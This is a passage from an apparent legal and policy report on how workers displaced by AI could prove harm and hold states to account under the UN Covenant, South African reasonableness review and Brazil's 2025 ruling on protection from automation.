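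The AI Index's figure for young software developers, a fall of nearly 20 per cent, is weaker evidence on its own because it covers one occupation, in an industry that had hired heavily during the pandemic. It is more persuasive alongside the payroll study, where the pattern also appears outside computing.

Freelancers may have better evidence than employees. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) describes work by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to AI lost jobs and earnings after the release of ChatGPT and two image generators. Because these products were released on known dates, a before-and-after comparison is easier to defend. A freelance illustrator has no dismissal to challenge, but she could use this evidence in a claim about social security.

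Evidence from earlier automation supports both sides. Marciniak reviews studies of industrial robots which found that exposed areas of the United States lost jobs and wages, while cheaper robots in Japan raised employment because firms expanded. In Germany, robots displaced manufacturing workers, but total local employment held up, partly because services grew and partly because fewer young people entered manufacturing. A government cannot rebut a complaint about job losses in one sector by showing that national employment is healthy.

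### Why exposure is not displacement

In 2025 the ILO estimated that one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. Like the ILO's figures for women and men, this estimate measures what the technology could do, so claimants cannot use it alone to show that AI caused a loss of work. Only 3.3 per cent of world employment fell into the highest exposure category.

An exposed job disappears only if the employer adopts the technology, the technology works well enough, and the employer cuts posts instead of producing more or reassigning staff. Each step can fail. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about a quarter of US workplaces used AI in late 2026. A study of 5,172 customer-support agents at one company found that AI help raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent. As Marciniak notes, the company could use that gain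 to cut staff or to serve more customers, and the researchers warned against drawing conclusions about employment. In the ADP data, about 30 per cent of the occupations in the most exposed fifth gained young workers.

### Employers' own explanations

An employer's statement that AI replaced its staff seems to be the simplest proof, but employers attribute few layoffs to AI. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

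Companies have reason to overstate AI's role in job cuts, since investors would rather hear about automation than falling sales. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks the reasons employers give, counted 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, a drop too large and sudden to reflect a change in AI's usefulness. CME Group (2026) also advises caution with the Challenger report, which counts announcements and does not separate imminent layoffs from distant ones. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the attributions rose again in November, this time from insurers and consumer-goods makers as well as technology firms. By then, employers had blamed AI for 142,393 cuts that year, or 21 per cent of all those announced.

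Some of these companies may be cutting staff to pay for AI, not because AI does the work. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said in April that the money for the roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. A worker laid off to fund AI would have kept her job but for AI, so she might satisfy the ordinary test of causation. But a law that covers only workers "replaced" by AI could exclude her, because AI isn't doing her work.

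Employers can understate AI's role as well, to avoid bad publicity, a union dispute or a lawsuit. So a court should give limited weight to an employer's public claim that AI did or did not cause a layoff. A budget paper written before the layoff is much better evidence.

### Jobs that nobody offered

The payroll study's findings also make it harder to identify a claimant, because the shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Rates of leaving or losing a job fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed.

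Suppose that a sector used to hire 100 juniors a year from 1,000 applicants, and that AI alone has cut this to 81. Then 919 people are rejected, of whom 19 would otherwise have had a job. Each rejected applicant can show only about a 2 per cent chance that she lost a job because of AI, but a court requires more than 50 per cent. Every individual claim would therefore fail, even if the harm to the group were beyond dispute. Disclosure of documents would not help, because no company knows which 19 they were.

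When workers are dismissed, there is at least someone to bring a claim, and evidence of what happens to them can support a claim for compensation. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that dismissed workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most.

### Disclosure rules

Governments could get better evidence by requiring employers to report what they know. In the United States, proposals to do this usually start from WARN, the law on advance notice of mass layoffs.

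| Rule | What employers must report | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | Whether technology or automation contributed, and which technology | In use since March 2025; no notice has cited AI |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether a mass layoff is connected to AI or other new technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Extra details when AI causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in July 2027 |
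| New York AI Labor Information Act | AI's effect on hiring and business practices, every year | Passed by both houses in June 2026; sponsors urged the governor to sign it in August |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, by companies and federal agencies | Bills in both houses of Congress |

More than 160 companies filed notices in New York in the first year or so, and not one attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, the National Law Review found. It is hard to believe that AI played no part in any of them, so employers are probably not reporting it. An employment lawyer quoted by Giella blames the lack of guidance on what counts as an AI-related layoff. Many layoffs are also too small to require a notice. A layoff of 25 people triggers the duty only if they make up at least a third of the site's employees; otherwise the threshold is 250 (Gutstein and Uddin,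 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). An unticked box is therefore poor evidence that AI was not involved. But if the employer's internal papers contradict it, the clerk's lawyer can use the box to attack the employer's credibility.

California's legislators considered going much further. One draft of SB 951 covered job losses "caused in whole or primarily" by AI, with a threshold of 25 workers, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. An analysis by the California Legislature describes a duty to give notice when AI led an employer to stop hiring. The notice would have included the type of system, who developed or sold it and why the employer used it, providing evidence about jobs that were never offered. Thomson Reuters (2026) noted that by June the bill covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers "caused in whole" by automation. Almost any employer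 could avoid that test by citing a second reason. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) describes the enacted law as covering layoffs, relocations and terminations "caused by" AI, with thresholds and penalties unchanged.

New York's second measure would be more useful to a union. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) says it would require reports from businesses with more than 50 employees, including on AI's impact on hiring, whether or not they had laid anyone off.

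### Harm that has not happened yet

The campaign group's main evidence would be forecasts like Goldman's that AI could displace one in 11 workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that the bank's economist Joseph Briggs also found that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns. If that pattern continues, low unemployment today is weak evidence that the risk is small, and the losses would come when the state's budget was weakest.

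Forecasts cannot prove that a right has been violated. Marciniak distinguishes a risk to the enjoyment of a right from a violation established in law. The UN complaints procedure makes the same distinction in practice, because complainants must claim to be victims of a violation.

Some national courts have accepted claims about future harm. In *Urgenda* (2019) the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster, although much of the damage lay decades ahead. The risk had to be "real and immediate", but the court took "immediate" to mean that the risk directly threatened the people concerned, not that it would happen soon. A claimant could use that reasoning in a case about AI, but *Urgenda* concerned the rights to life and to private and family life, which courts protect more strictly than the right to work. The Dutch government also accepted the climate science,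 whereas forecasters disagree about how AI will affect jobs. A defendant would answer Goldman's forecast with the ILO Director-General's milder conclusion.

A government's own forecasts may matter more than a bank's, because they show what the government knew. Statements by individual politicians count for less, since an individual politician does not speak for the state. When Senator Josh Hawley promoted the federal reporting bill, for example, he cited projections that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years.

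### When the complaint is a missing policy

The union and the campaign group can avoid most of these problems by arguing instead that the state has no adequate plan for AI. They would then not have to prove that AI took anyone's job, but they would have to prove that the state had a duty to plan, that it made no plan or left AI out of its plan, and that it knew or should have known of the risk.

The same evidence then counts for much more. Exposure estimates do not prove displacement, but they are good evidence of which groups a plan should cover. The payroll study's caveats about causes also matter less, because a government does not need to be certain before it starts preparing. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court cited forecasts in its 2025 ruling on a law that Congress had never passed.

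A government also benefits less from the lack of data. Its employment strategy is supposed to include indicators, so a ministry that says nobody knows how many jobs have been lost to AI can be asked why it has not tried to find out, and citing New York's empty notices would be a poor answer.

Proving that the state lacks a policy is easier than proving that AI caused a job loss, but it does less for the individual worker. A court that finds a policy missing can order the state to produce one, while a dismissed clerk who wants compensation still has to show why she lost her job.

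## Arguing that the state has done too little

A union that accuses a government of having no plan for AI needs a standard for how much the government should have done. The Covenant's standard is in Article 2(1), which applies to every right in the treaty. The usual guide to the article's wording is the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 3* (1990).

### Article 2(1), phrase by phrase

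Each state undertakes "to take steps". According to the UN Committee, nothing else in the article limits this duty, so a shortage of money does not excuse a state that does nothing. Full realization of the rights may take decades, but the steps must begin within a reasonably short time after the Covenant enters into force for the state and aim as clearly as possible at those rights. A funded retraining scheme for clerical workers would count, but a minister's speech about digital skills would not. The Committee did not say how quickly a state that already has an employment policy must adapt it to a new threat, so governments will be able to dispute the timing as long as forecasts of AI's effects disagree.

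States must use "all appropriate means, including particularly the adoption of legislative measures". They choose the means, but they should explain why they consider them the most appropriate, and the Committee makes the final judgment. It also thought legislation might be indispensable for many purposes under Articles 6 to 9, which include work and social security. A government that responded to AI with a voluntary code for employers would have to defend that choice. But the Committee also wrote that the undertaking neither requires nor precludes any particular economic system. It would be very hard to derive from this a duty to shield jobs from competition or new technology.

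Both sides can rely on the words "to the maximum of its available resources". A poor state can lawfully do less than a rich one, although its resources include any help available from abroad. It must still strive for the widest possible enjoyment of the rights, and even in a severe recession it must protect vulnerable people through "relatively low-cost targeted programmes". However short of resources it is, it must also monitor how far people go without their rights and devise strategies to promote those rights. These last two duties are probably the most useful part of General Comment 3 for a claim about AI, because counting displaced workers and writing a plan for them cost very little compared with supporting them financially.

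The phrase "achieving progressively" gives states time, but they must use it to move "as expeditiously and effectively as possible".

### The minimum core

The UN Committee uses the minimum core to distinguish a state that is moving slowly from one that is failing. It presumes a breach if a significant number of people in a country lack essential food, essential primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education. Once a claimant proves this deprivation, a government that says it lacked the money to prevent it must show how it used its resources.

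Deprivation is hard to prove after a job loss. A redundant actuary with savings and a working spouse still has food and a home. Claimants would need evidence beyond layoff figures that displaced workers are going hungry, losing their homes or missing medical treatment. A claim based on the lack of a national employment strategy is easier to make, because a state without one breaches a core obligation under the right to work whether or not anyone is hungry.

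### Reasonableness review in South Africa

South Africa's Constitutional Court declined to adopt the minimum core and developed its own test. Sections 26 and 27 of the constitution require the state to take "reasonable legislative and other measures", within its available resources, to realise the rights progressively. The Court reads "progressive realisation" as the Covenant does, but focuses on the word "reasonable".

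Irene Grootboom lived in Wallacedene, a shack settlement near Cape Town with no water supply or sewage removal. Some residents had been on the waiting list for low-cost housing for up to seven years. In 1998 she and others moved onto private land earmarked for such housing. In May 1999 the municipality paid for their eviction, and workers bulldozed and burnt their homes. They ended up under plastic sheeting on a sports field as the winter rains began.

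In *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom* (2000), South Africa's Constitutional Court found that the state had breached the right of access to adequate housing. Justice Zak Yacoob, writing for the Court, called the state's housing programme a major achievement. But the Western Cape was building about 22,000 houses a year while demand grew by 20,000, and greater Cape Town alone was short of 206,000. Most people would wait many years, and the national programme offered nothing in the meantime to those with no roof at all. The Court held that a programme is unreasonable if it leaves out a significant part of society, or the people in most desperate need, even if its overall statistics are improving. A programme must also have a budget and a clear division of tasks, and the state must review it continuously and carry it out properly.

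The Court will not ask whether the state could have adopted better measures or spent public money better. It also did not give Mrs Grootboom a right to a house on demand, and she was still living in a shack when she died in 2008. Yacoob did not define a minimum core, because some people need land, some need a house as well and others need only finance. The UN Committee had developed the idea over a decade of reading states' reports, and the Court had no comparable information. Yacoob left open the possibility that a minimum core could help to show what is reasonable in a case with enough evidence.

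*Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign* (2002) was about nevirapine, which reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby at birth. The government supplied the drug at two pilot sites in each province and stopped doctors in other public hospitals from prescribing it for this purpose, although the manufacturer had offered it free for five years. The government said it still had to study safety and the cost of counselling and testing. The Court found it unreasonable to keep a simple and potentially lifesaving treatment from everyone outside the pilots, and ordered the government to lift the restriction. It again refused to enforce a minimum core, because the state could not give everyone even a core service immediately. Displaced workers could use the case if a government ran a cheap and successful retraining scheme in two cities and kept it there for years.

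In *Khosa v Minister of Social Development* (2004), destitute Mozambican permanent residents who had lived in South Africa for years challenged a law that reserved old-age and child grants for citizens. The Constitutional Court held that the state may distinguish between groups, but that excluding permanent residents was unreasonable, and it extended the grants to them. A government that limited a benefit for people displaced by AI to former employees or to citizens could expect freelancers or migrants to cite *Khosa*.

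The claimants lost in *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (2009). The city had installed prepayment meters in Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, which gave each household 6,000 litres of free water a month and then shut off until someone bought more. For a household of eight, that is about 25 litres per person per day. The residents asked for 50. One lower court ordered 50, and a second reduced that to 42. The Constitutional Court declined to set an amount, holding that this was a task for elected government and that the city's policy was reasonable.

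The *Mazibuko* judgment is still useful to claimants because the Court listed the situations in which it would intervene: when the state has taken no steps, when its measures are unreasonable because they ignore those in most desperate need, when they contain unreasonable exclusions, and when the state never reviews them. The Court also required the government to disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and its reasons. Johannesburg kept amending its policy during the case, and the Court counted this as a benefit of the litigation.

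David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar who favours a minimum core, objects that a court cannot judge whether a measure is reasonable without first deciding what the right entitles people to. This is a good objection to *Mazibuko*, where the question was how much water people need, but it matters less when the government has done nothing.

The UN Committee uses both tests. Under Article 8 of the Optional Protocol, it must consider whether the steps a state has taken are reasonable and bear in mind that a range of policies may be acceptable. It still uses the minimum core too.

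### The grant for unemployed adults

South Africa's pending case on income support is the closest precedent for people who lose their work to AI, because it concerns working-age adults who cannot support themselves. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for unemployed people aged 18 to 59 who had no income and no other grant. It paid 350 rand (about 20 US dollars) a month.

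In April 2022 the government moved the grant from disaster law to its ordinary social assistance law, began accepting only online applications, and cut the income limit from 595 rand a month to 350. Applications fell from more than 15.8 million in March to about 8.1 million in April, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. After the campaign group Black Sash sued, the government settled and raised the income limit to 624 rand, which matched the official food poverty line it was using. That line had risen to 760 rand by 2023, but the grant did not increase until April 2024, when it rose by 20 rand.

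The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala, in *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), ruled for them on almost every point:

- The social security agency must also take applications at its offices, since many of the poorest people have no smartphone or internet access.
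- "Income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. The agency had been counting any deposit, including gifts and money that applicants were holding for others.
- The agency may not rely on automated checks against government databases, which were out of date, or against bank accounts, which do not show why money arrived.
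- Applicants may submit new evidence when they appeal, which the government had conceded.
- The agency may not stop paying approved applicants because the year's budget has run out, although this had never happened.
- The agency's failure to pay approved applicants on time is unlawful. Between 10 and 15 per cent of them went unpaid each month, and the agency must produce a plan to fix this.
- Both the 370-rand grant and the 624-rand income limit are unconstitutional.

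The claimants lost on two screening questions about how applicants got by and what money they had received, which the judge thought legitimate.

Twala accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud, but objected that the government had used these ones to reduce the number of recipients and save money. By the government's own estimate, about 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, but he found that it had budgeted for only 10.5 million. Even that figure looks too high, because the 33.6 billion rand in the 2024/25 budget would pay about 7.6 million people 370 rand a month for a year. He relied on a 2011 housing case in which the Constitutional Court ruled that Johannesburg could not excuse itself by saying it had not budgeted for something "if it should indeed have planned and budgeted for it".

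The government admitted that inflation had eroded the grant, but said that it could not afford more. Twala held that it was not enough to say so. The Treasury had called any increase unaffordable, and then the government had found 20 rand for one without explaining where the money came from. Twala declined to set a figure, out of respect for the separation of powers. He gave the Minister of Social Development four months, rather than the roughly two years the government had asked for, to produce a plan that would make up the lost value and raise both the grant and the income limit over time. The plan had to take account of inflation, poverty lines and the need not to exclude anyone living in poverty.

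None of the claimants had to prove why anyone was out of work. A call-centre worker whose employer replaced her with software would qualify on the same terms as a laid-off miner, so she would avoid the difficulty of proving that AI was the cause. She would also get no more than he does, whatever she used to earn.

The judgment is weakest on cost. Twala called the estimates speculative and cited *Khosa*, where including permanent residents would have added less than 2 per cent to spending on grants, excluding the child grants on which the government had already conceded. The sums here are much larger. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury's lawyer told the appeal hearing the cost would be 93 to 139 billion rand a year, or 37 to 56 per cent of a social assistance budget of about 250 billion. The claimants' lawyer replied that they wanted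 gradual increases and that the 20-rand rise had cost only about 2 billion. He added that in 2023 the social development department had itself considered grants of 430 to 663 rand, and that the Treasury had calculated their cost. If the appeal judges narrow the ruling, they are most likely to remove the part about the amount.

The findings on access look more likely to survive the appeal. One appeal judge asked why the agency's offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". The government's side warned of "administrative paralysis" if staff had to process this many applications by hand. The claimants said that the databases had a 33 per cent error rate and that 99 per cent of internal appeals were rejected, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*.

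The case has not yet brought recipients any more money, and for now it is delaying a reform that many of them want. *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025) reports that Twala let the government appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness". The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were still receiving 370 rand. The government had extended the grant to March 2028, but at the Treasury's insistence it had paused its permanent policy on basic income support until the court decides.

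### A state with no plan

Suppose that AI has replaced 150,000 workers in a country with a GDP of 200 billion in local currency. Unemployment insurance covers 35 per cent of them. The other 97,500 were freelancers, casual workers or recent recruits, and they get nothing because the country has no assistance scheme for people without insurance. The government spends 500 million a year subsidising companies that invest in AI, and its employment strategy does not mention AI.

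A union and an anti-poverty group propose a benefit of 400 a month for six months. This would cost 2,400 per person, or 234 million for all 97,500. The total is 0.12 per cent of GDP and a little under half of one year's AI subsidy.

Their strongest argument is that the state has no plan, and this argument should succeed under both tests. Under the Covenant, an employment strategy that leaves these workers out falls short of the minimum core. The strategy must also follow the right process. OHCHR cites the ILO's expert committee, which wants governments to consult representatives of the people affected both before they write an employment policy and while they apply it. A South African court would intervene because the state has taken no steps. The government's best defence is that its general programmes cover anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. That would be a good defence if it were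 true, since nobody has a right to a plan specifically about AI, but the programmes leave out 97,500 people.

The argument that the state has excluded the worst-off should also succeed, though it is harder to make. A scheme that misses 65 per cent of the people affected leaves out a significant part of society, as the housing programme did in *Grootboom*. But the claimants must show that many of the 97,500 are in real need, and the government could answer that some of them are better off than farm labourers who never had a steady job. The claimants should therefore present the evicted call-centre temp's case first and that of the translator with a paid-off flat later. If the country were poor, the government could also say that it had chosen to cover other risks first, as General Comment 19 permits.

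The more serious difficulty is who else would have to be paid. A court that took equality as seriously as the judges did in *Khosa* would ask why somebody who lost uninsured work to AI should get 400 a month while her neighbour, whose shop closed, gets nothing. Suppose there are 900,000 other uninsured unemployed people:

| Recipients and duration | People | Cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
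| Uninsured workers replaced by AI, six months | 97,500 | 234 million | 0.12% |
| The same workers, twelve months | 97,500 | 468 million | 0.23% |
| All uninsured unemployed people, six months | 997,500 | 2.39 billion | 1.2% |

The cost rises tenfold, and the claim starts to resemble the South African one. The claimants can defend the narrower benefit as a first step, because a state that realizes rights progressively has to start somewhere. They might also argue that the government helped to cause these losses by subsidizing AI, but they would then again have to prove that AI was the cause.

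The two tests treat the 500 million subsidy differently. A court applying the minimum core could ask why a state that cannot feed its unemployed is paying companies to buy software, because basic needs must come first. The UN Committee reasoned similarly in *Ben Djazia and Bellili v Spain* (2017), which concerned a family evicted from a rented flat in Madrid. The Committee counted it against Spain that regional authorities had sold public housing to investment companies while demand for it exceeded supply. Under reasonableness review, a court will not ask whether the state could have spent the 500 million better, but the subsidy would still weaken a defence that the state cannot find 234 million. The government will reply that the subsidy pays for itself through growth, and will have to produce figures. If it can, the argument about the subsidy becomes much weaker.

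A request for exactly 400 a month would probably fail, as the request for 50 litres of water did in *Mazibuko*. A court is more likely to order the government to design a benefit and justify the level it chooses. The claimants' costing would still help, because the ministry would have to explain why its own figure was lower.

The claim would almost certainly fail if the union asked the court to stop companies from deploying AI. The breach is the lack of protection, which the state can fix without keeping anyone in their old job. A halt would also do nothing for the 97,500 people who have already lost their work. Most importantly, under both tests the state may choose its own measures as long as they are good enough. A request to cancel the subsidy would fail for the same reason, unless the government had no other way to pay for basic needs.

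### Is the duty too vague to breach?

A government's lawyers might argue that "steps", "progressively" and "available resources" are so flexible that no court could say when a state has breached the Covenant. Governments raised this objection while considering the Optional Protocol, and the International Commission of Jurists, an organization of lawyers that campaigns for human rights, answered it in *Responses to States' Concerns* (2003). Siddiqui applies the objection to AI. She thinks states are unlikely to be liable for unemployment that AI causes, because they decide for themselves how to use their resources and the Covenant's drafters did not have AI in mind.

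The best reply is that courts have already found breaches of very similarly worded obligations. South Africa's constitution took "progressive realisation" from the Covenant, and governments lost in *Grootboom*, *Treatment Action Campaign* and *Khosa*. The UN Committee has found violations in most of the complaints it decided on the merits. Judges also routinely apply words like "reasonable" in negligence and unfair dismissal cases without a numerical threshold.

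In a 2007 statement, the UN Committee listed the factors it considers when judging whether a state has done enough, including whether the state's steps were deliberate, concrete and targeted, how quickly it took them, whether it discriminated, and whether it put disadvantaged people first. If a state blames a lack of resources, the Committee also considers the country's level of development, the seriousness of the breach and whether the state looked for low-cost options. These factors do not produce a single right answer, but a government with no employment strategy, no data on displacement and no help for uninsured workers would do badly on nearly all of them.

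Siddiqui doubts that a state can be held liable for unemployment itself. But the claim in the example is that the state did nothing about a foreseeable problem, and she accepts that international law can address such inaction.

The vagueness of the tests is a much better defence for a government that has done something. If the country in the example gave uninsured workers 150 a month for three months, at a cost of about 44 million, the claimants would have to argue that this was too little, and neither test gives a clear figure. They could point to an official benchmark such as the food poverty line, as the claimants did in South Africa, and ask the government to explain the gap. A government could also publish a strategy that promises reskilling and then delay carrying it out. Under *Grootboom* the state has to implement its programme, so the claimants could return to court with evidence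 that nobody had been trained. That might take years, and by then many of the 97,500 workers would have found other work or given up looking.

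## Brazil's constitutional right to protection from automation

Unlike the Covenant, Brazil's constitution mentions automation. Item XXVII of Article 7 gives workers a right to "protection in the face of automation, in the form of the law". In October 2025 the Supreme Federal Court ruled unanimously that Congress had breached the constitution by failing to pass that law in 37 years, and gave it 24 months to do so.

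### A right that depends on a statute

The words "in the form of the law" make this one of the Article 7 rights that need a statute, so nobody can rely on the clause to sue an employer until Congress passes one. If a bank in São Paulo dismissed a clerk in 2026 because software could do her job, the clause added nothing to the compensation that Brazilian law gives anyone dismissed without cause.

Brazil wrote its constitution in 1987 and 1988, after two decades of military rule. The Supremo Tribunal Federal's full judgment in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* (2025) includes a transcript of the justices' debate, in which Justice Cármen Lúcia said she believed that Fernando Henrique Cardoso, then a senator and later president, wrote the clause. She also remembered debating his bill on automation in 1993 or 1994, on a bar association panel with Luís Roberto Barroso, now the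 justice in charge of the case. Barroso had forgotten the event, but both of them found the bill, No. 74 of 1990. A thirty-year-old memory is not firm evidence of who drafted the clause, but the episode shows that an early supporter tried to put it into effect and failed.

A deputy introduced the first bill to implement the right in 1988, the year the constitution came into force. In its defence to the lawsuit, the Chamber of Deputies listed 15 bills, nine of them from 1988 to 1992 and only two from after 2000. The Senate listed four of its own, three shelved and one pending. Justice Flávio Dino, a former member of Congress, said that none of the bills had come to a vote.

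### The arguments

Prosecutor-General Augusto Aras brought the case in 2022 as a direct action over an unconstitutional omission, known by its Portuguese initials as ADO 73. He argued that the clause obliges Congress to protect workers as machines replace them, and to protect their health and safety, since machines can overload the people who work alongside them. He cited an estimate that Brazil could lose up to half its jobs to automation. He also relied on the principle, which Brazilian courts apply to fundamental rights, that the state may not protect a right too little. He asked the Court to declare the omission and set a reasonable deadline for correcting it.

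Both houses of Congress replied that there was no omission, because legislators had repeatedly introduced bills. The Senate added that writing rules for every occupation is hard while technology keeps changing, and that political agreement was difficult to reach. The Chamber argued that once the legislative process has begun, nobody can accuse the legislature of delay.

The Advocate-General, who defends the federal government's laws in court, agreed with Congress and also objected to the remedy. Under Article 103 of the constitution, the Court notifies the responsible branch of government of an omission, but only administrative bodies must then act within thirty days. He argued that a deadline for Congress would therefore violate the separation of powers.

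The Unified Workers' Central (CUT), a national federation of unions, supported the Prosecutor-General, and its lawyer addressed the Court in August 2024. The national association of labour prosecutors also presented oral argument, and the Brazilian Socialist Party joined the case. The National Confederation of Industry took part on the employers' side. Justice André Mendonça also raised the concern that a new law would increase companies' costs.

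### Barroso's opinion

The Court used to accept the Chamber's argument that an omission ends as soon as Congress starts work on a bill. It changed its position in 2007 in a case about a missing law on the creation of municipalities. Justice Gilmar Mendes held that slow and difficult negotiation is normal in a democracy but does not excuse obvious neglect. Barroso applied the newer rule to automation in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73*, reasoning that bills in progress do not cure the omission because only a statute makes the right effective. Courts elsewhere may find this the most useful part of his opinion, because a government sued for having no plan for AI can nearly always produce a draft, a working group or a consultation.

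He then considered what such a law could contain under the constitution, which protects free enterprise as well as the value of human work and requires the state to promote technological development. He concluded from these provisions that the protection "cannot mean limits on technological progress".

That conclusion is broader than his reasons support. A duty to promote research does not stop the state from regulating how employers use the results. Barroso himself accepted limits on technology in the same opinion, writing that employers must not use technologies that are harmful or impose exhausting rhythms of work. The sentence makes most sense as a rule that Congress may not stop automation as such, which leaves room for rules on how companies introduce it.

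Barroso thought that the main content of the protection should be training for workers whose posts disappear, so that their employer can move them to other work or they can find a new job elsewhere. From the bills that had come before Congress he took four further or overlapping ideas:

- bargaining between companies and unions to soften the effects and reuse staff in other roles;
- priority for keeping older workers, who find it harder to get another job;
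- training programmes run by the state, companies or unions;
- instruction in health and safety for people who start working with the new systems.

The Court had also asked other countries for information through the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Spain, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic had no specific statute on automation, but considered that protection included preventing dismissals for technical or economic reasons, for example by moving the employee to another role. At the hearing Barroso was less ambitious, mentioning only training and, possibly, a social safety net. He described these remarks as obiter dictum, meaning they are not binding.

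His evidence about jobs would have been weak in a claim for damages. He relied on the consultancy McKinsey's estimate that Brazil could lose up to half its jobs, and on an OECD estimate that 14 per cent of jobs in its mostly rich member states were at high risk of automation. McKinsey's studies of that period estimated what technology could do in theory, as the ILO's exposure figures do. Both estimates predate ChatGPT. Barroso himself remarked that Brazil was close to full employment. None of this affected the result, because the complaint was about a missing law.

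### Should Congress have a deadline?

Barroso first proposed only to declare the omission, with no deadline or interim rules. He wrote that Congress should choose the model of regulation, partly because judges may lack the technical knowledge. At the hearing he added that AI was changing too fast for a deadline to make sense, and that he disliked giving orders that nobody would obey. The Court can sometimes write temporary rules if Congress misses a deadline, but he said he would not know how to regulate automation, so an order with a deadline would be "a bell without a clapper".

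Justice Alexandre de Moraes had already agreed with Barroso in an online session in September 2025. Dino then moved the case to an in-person hearing, which took place on 9 October.

Dino objected to Barroso's suggestion that the clause had become somewhat obsolete. He thought it had become more urgent, because earlier machines mostly replaced physical labour while AI replaces intelligence, which puts workers at every skill level at risk. He accepted that the subject was complicated but wrote that this did not excuse 36 years of delay. He saw uncertainty about the technology as a reason to legislate soon, since workers already have less bargaining power than employers. He also mentioned the risk to social security funding.

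On timing, Dino's argument is better than Barroso's. If rapid change were a reason not to set a deadline, Congress could wait for as long as AI keeps improving. The law will probably be out of date soon after it passes, as Dino conceded, but Congress can amend it. Barroso's worry about enforcement is harder to answer. Dino replied that orders of this kind help parliamentary debate, but that is only a hope about how legislators will react.

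Dino proposed a deadline of 18 months, the Court's usual period. Barroso said that he had no strong objection and that an earlier draft of his opinion had included a deadline. By the end of the hearing, Barroso had changed his vote to 24 months, and the other justices joined him. The deadline falls in about October 2027. The Congress elected in October 2026 takes office in February 2027 and will have about eight months to legislate.

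### The other justices

The unanimous result covers real differences about what Congress should do.

Justice Cristiano Zanin proposed reading "automation" broadly, so that the protection would cover any technological change that affects workers' rights, in every sector, although in 1988 the word might have suggested factories and farms. Under this reading, employers of office staff could not argue that a chatbot falls outside what the drafters meant by automation. He also found Brazil's existing laws insufficient, including the National Digital Education Policy of 2023, because the constitution requires measures against the consequences of new technology for workers, and a general training scheme does not meet that requirement.

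Mendonça gave those existing programmes much more weight. He agreed there was an omission, but thought training schemes and social assistance already filled part of the gap, and feared that a hurried law would add costs in a country that already lags behind in technology. He noted that the Prosecutor-General, not the unions, had brought the case, that CUT was the only union body to join it, and that nobody had presented oral argument that day. He took this as a sign that workers were not pressing for the law.

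That inference is weak. CUT and the labour prosecutors had presented their arguments at earlier sessions, and the Court has held that central federations such as CUT cannot bring cases of this type. But confederations of unions can, and they brought none over the clause for more than thirty years, so Mendonça had some basis for his doubt. He preferred Barroso's original version, which had no deadline, but did not oppose adding one.

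Cármen Lúcia said that the important word in the clause is "protection". She argued that the law need not set the pace of automation but must ensure that people are protected. Justice Dias Toffoli thought that protection now means preparing workers for new technology, and mentioned that Brazil is short of more than a million programmers. Mendes would not consider a ban. He supported better training and a deadline, and raised the idea of a minimum income for people whose occupations disappear.

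Toffoli's comparison with ox-cart drivers who learned to drive tractors assumes that the new work goes to people, as it did with tractors. If AI can also do much of the programming, as it now does at the leading AI companies, training a million programmers may be poor protection. Barroso's related point, that an Uber driver will not turn into a computer programmer, is a good reason for Congress not to rely on training alone.

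### The bills before Congress

Dino quoted three bills at length to show that Congress could protect workers without stopping innovation. A further bill came after the ruling.

| Bill | What it would require of employers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1091/2019 (Chamber) | Bargain with the union before automating; keep conditions at least as good for remaining staff; follow an order of priority when redeploying people | Pending at the time of the ruling |
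| 4035/2019 (Senate) | Give the union six months' notice and bargain; automate dangerous work first; avoid heavier workloads; offer voluntary redundancy; compensate dismissed workers | Pending when the Senate answered the lawsuit |
| 2421/2023 (Chamber) | No direct duty in the part Dino quoted; creates a basic income fund for workers whom AI pushes into worse-paid work | Under consideration together with 1091/2019 |
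| 1102/2026 (Senate) | A new chapter of the labour code on protection from automation | Awaiting dispatch since 11 March 2026 |

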